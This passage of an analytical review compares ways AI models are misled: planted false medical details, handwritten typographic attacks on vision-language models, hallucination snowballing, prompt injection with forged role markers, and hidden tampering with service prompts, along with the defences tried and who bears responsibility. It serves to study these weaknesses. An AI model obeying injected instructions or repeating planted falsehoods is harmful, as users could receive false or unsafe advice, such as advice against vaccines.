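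Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Making the output deterministic did not significantly reduce the rates, so random word choice was probably not the main cause.

Without a warning, the newer GPT-5 did no better, adopting or elaborating on an invented detail in 65% of runs in Omar, Agbareia and colleagues' *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025). A single warning prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%, a much larger improvement than GPT-4o's.

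These hallucinations differ from false objects in image descriptions because the model had no picture to contradict the prompt, and the false detail came from the user. The closest visual equivalent would be asking what colour the umbrella is in a photograph without one.

It is also unclear how well the invented cases represent ordinary use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies the 2025 study as not mimicking real-world conditions because of "Intentional Misrepresentation". A follow-up partly answers this objection by using real hospital discharge summaries, though the errors in them were still deliberate. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each summary and found that models frequently repeated false or unsafe advice.

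### Misleading words in the picture

For a typographic attack, the picture itself can supply the evidence against the false text. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". They asked each model which of the two the picture showed. For comparison, they covered the writing with the colour of the note and left everything else in the photograph unchanged. The 1,162 pairs of pictures gave these accuracies, in per cent:

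| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

Gemma 3 12B did hardly better than chance when the note was legible, since guessing would get half of these questions right. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that larger language models reduce the weakness. That holds for the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 models, but Gemma 3 12B did worse than the 4-billion version, which scored 58.1%.

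Part of the weakness lies in the image encoder. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces typographic attacks on CLIP to particular attention heads in the later half of the encoder's layers, which pass on information about written words. Switching these heads off improved results on pictures with misleading text by up to 22% and lowered them by less than 1% on ordinary pictures. The LLaVA models in the table all use the same CLIP encoder, yet the 34B version resisted the notes far better than the 7B one, so the language model can apparently correct for much of what the encoder passes on.

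An unrelated word is also a fairly weak attack. Lu and colleagues tested four other models on several collections, including one in which a vision-language model wrote misleading text tailored to each picture. On that collection, accuracy was 17.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 11.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B, 4.5% for InternVL3.5-8B and 54.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. On the real photographs from SCAM, the same models scored between 78.7% and 99.1%.

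Typographic attacks are harder to filter than forged control tokens, because users often want the model to read the words in a picture. The defence in *QuISE* makes two copies of the picture, replaces the suspicious text in each with a different irrelevant word, and accepts a new answer only if both copies produce it. This corrected 68 to 75% of the errors the attacks caused. But on harmless questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score, and 40% when the defence used a single replacement.

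### Snowballing from an earlier error

A model can mislead itself without an attacker. In hallucination snowballing, a model accepts an earlier false statement and builds further errors on it. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked three models to describe pictures, then asked each model about something it had described wrongly. Among questions that the models could answer correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the answers repeated the earlier mistake.

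For a larger test, the researchers supplied the mistakes themselves. ChatGPT wrote false descriptions for 4,973 questions about pictures, and each conversation presented the false description as the model's own first answer. Two control conversations replaced it with a correct description or an irrelevant exchange. The models, all from 2023, answered these shares of the questions correctly, in per cent:

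| Model | Question alone | After a correct description | After an irrelevant exchange | After a false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2 | 89.3 | 65.4 | 15.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 59.9 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1 | 75.4 | 56.5 | 21.4 |
| CogVLM | 75.2 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 2.6 |

The irrelevant exchange did little harm, so the false content mattered far more than the presence of an earlier turn. GPT-4V, tested without the controls, fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%, and sometimes corrected the false description. (The published minimum drop of 31% for open models is in percentage points. It also applies only when the prompt asks for a short answer. Without that request, MiniGPT-4 lost 20.5 points.)

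LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the answer planted earlier in the conversation to 78% of the questions it had answered correctly when asked alone. It relied on the text even though the picture was available throughout. Zhong and colleagues tried to restore the picture's influence by mixing in the token scores the model produced without the earlier conversation. This raised accuracy after a false description from 15.0% to 32.8%, which was still less than half the model's accuracy with the question alone.

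A forced paragraph break could start the same process by causing the first error, and the model's reliance on its own words would then cause some of the others.

### Comparing the size of the effects

Only a few of these results can be compared directly. When InstructBLIP described MS-COCO photographs, a forced paragraph break raised the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the photograph by about 10 percentage points, while Gao and colleagues' verbose images raised it by 37 points. Even this comparison is rough, because the two studies used different methods to determine which objects were present.

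The handwritten notes and the false descriptions removed similar shares of the models' accuracy above chance. With the handwritten notes, LLaVA-1.6-7B lost 39 of the 47.5 points by which it had exceeded chance, or 82%. With the false descriptions in the snowballing test, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 56 of 71 points, or 79%, if guessing would score zero. The similarity could be a coincidence, because some of the snowballing questions may be easy to guess and the models were different versions.

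Success rates for prompt injection and planted details can't be compared directly with CHAIR scores. A model would probably not discuss an invented laboratory test unprompted, so the 66% average for planted details starts from a baseline near zero. InstructBLIP, by contrast, named a false object in 48% of its descriptions even without a forced break. An attacker who injects a prompt or plants a detail also chooses the falsehood, whereas a forced break might only produce a harmless one, such as an imaginary cup.

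A hallucination rate also does not show how serious the errors are. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object for this reason to counting all unsupported medical statements alike. An invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. Similarly, ten more false objects in image descriptions could matter very little if they are bowls and a great deal if they are traffic lights.

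### Whether structure adds to content

To find out what structure contributes, one can leave the content unchanged and compare

added effect = success with the structural change − success without it.

If the difference in success rate is near zero, the structure adds little to the effect of the content. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments on text-only agents, forging role markers with real control tokens made the attacker's instruction succeed 21 to 85 percentage points more often than naming the roles in plain words, depending on the model and the goal. The markers therefore made the attack considerably more effective, but the instruction still determined what the agent did.

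Structural changes can also weaken refusals when the wording of a request stays the same. Shayegani and colleagues observed this after swapping roles or moving the image placeholder. Their results were nearly the same with a picture of flowers as with one of firearms, so the picture's content can't explain the effect. They suggest that structural changes could also strengthen attacks that alter the wording, but their eight configurations combined structural changes only with each other.

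In typographic attacks, the meaning of the words matters much more than their appearance. Lu and colleagues took 600 attacked pictures and altered either the appearance or the meaning of the misleading words. Average accuracy for two models was 88.9% on clean pictures and 57.1% under attack. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the words raised it to 64.6%, and changing or removing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. However, the changes in appearance were mild (the rotation was only six degrees), and two of the five changes in meaning removed the text entirely. A stronger blur might have helped more by making the words unreadable.

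The apparent source of a text can affect whether a model accepts its claims. heise online's *Medical False Statements* reports that models accepted false medical claims only about 8.9% of the time when the text seemed to come from Reddit, but more often when it looked like a clinical note. Attributing a claim to an experienced clinician also made them accept it more often. These cues are ordinary words, but like a forged role marker, they make the same content seem to come from someone with more authority.

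Structure therefore seems to add most when it changes who appears to be speaking. This may partly explain why false descriptions were so effective in the snowballing test, where they appeared as the model's own answers. To test this, a control could present the same descriptions as the user's words. If the models then made fewer mistakes, attributing the descriptions to the model would have contributed to the effect.

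The paragraph break doesn't fit this pattern, since it adds no content and leaves the speaker unchanged. Its effect comes from what the model tends to write after a break. None of these studies combined a forced break with a planted false detail, so it isn't known whether the break would make a model more likely to accept one.

### Attacks, accidents and responsibility

An attack requires someone who manipulates a model to get a result that its user or operator wouldn't want, but the weakness can exist without an attacker. Omar says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental". A doctor's typing error may affect the answer in the same way as a detail invented to mislead the model, but the people responsible should be judged differently.

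A user who just wants three paragraphs about a holiday photograph isn't attacking the model, even if the second paragraph mentions a dog that isn't there. The fault lies with the model's developer, and also with the operator if the operator knew that longer descriptions were unreliable and gave no warning. But if a landlord keeps requesting longer descriptions of a flat until one mentions a balcony that doesn't exist, then prints it in an advertisement, the landlord is responsible for deceiving the tenants, even though the model made the error.

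A forged role marker on a web page is an attack if its author put it there to make visiting agents obey it, even if none do. The author is then chiefly to blame for any false output. If the application converted the marker into real control tokens, its developer shares the blame, because a safer encoder would have prevented that. If the application encoded the marker as ordinary text and the model still treated it as a new turn, the model's training is also at fault. Investigators would need a record of the token IDs to tell these two cases apart.

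The same characters could appear on a page that explains chat templates to programmers. That page isn't an attack and its author isn't at fault, although it might confuse a badly protected agent just as much.

Developers often supply the first words of an answer for harmless reasons, such as setting its format or language. But an opening like "The dog in the picture is" commits the answer to a dog, while "The picture shows" lets the model describe whatever is there. If there is no dog, the developer made the first false statement, so a hallucination count should exclude the supplied words. The count should still include any false details the model adds, since the model had the picture and could have contradicted the opening.

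The model and whoever wrote the false opening share responsibility for those added details. The snowballing results suggest that such an opening could cause many errors the model wouldn't otherwise make, though the false text in that test was a complete earlier answer, not the start of the current one. A developer who writes a false opening through carelessness has made a design mistake, but one who does it to deceive customers is attacking them through the model.

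Someone other than the developer may also have written the altered text. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* considers services that add their own prompt to each user's request before the model receives it. An attacker who changes this prompt can, for example, make the model advise against a vaccine, and the patient never sees the change. Tampering with a supplied opening would be similarly hidden from the user if the application didn't mark which words came from the model. The attacker would be to blame for the false output, and the service would share the blame if it had failed to protect its prompts.
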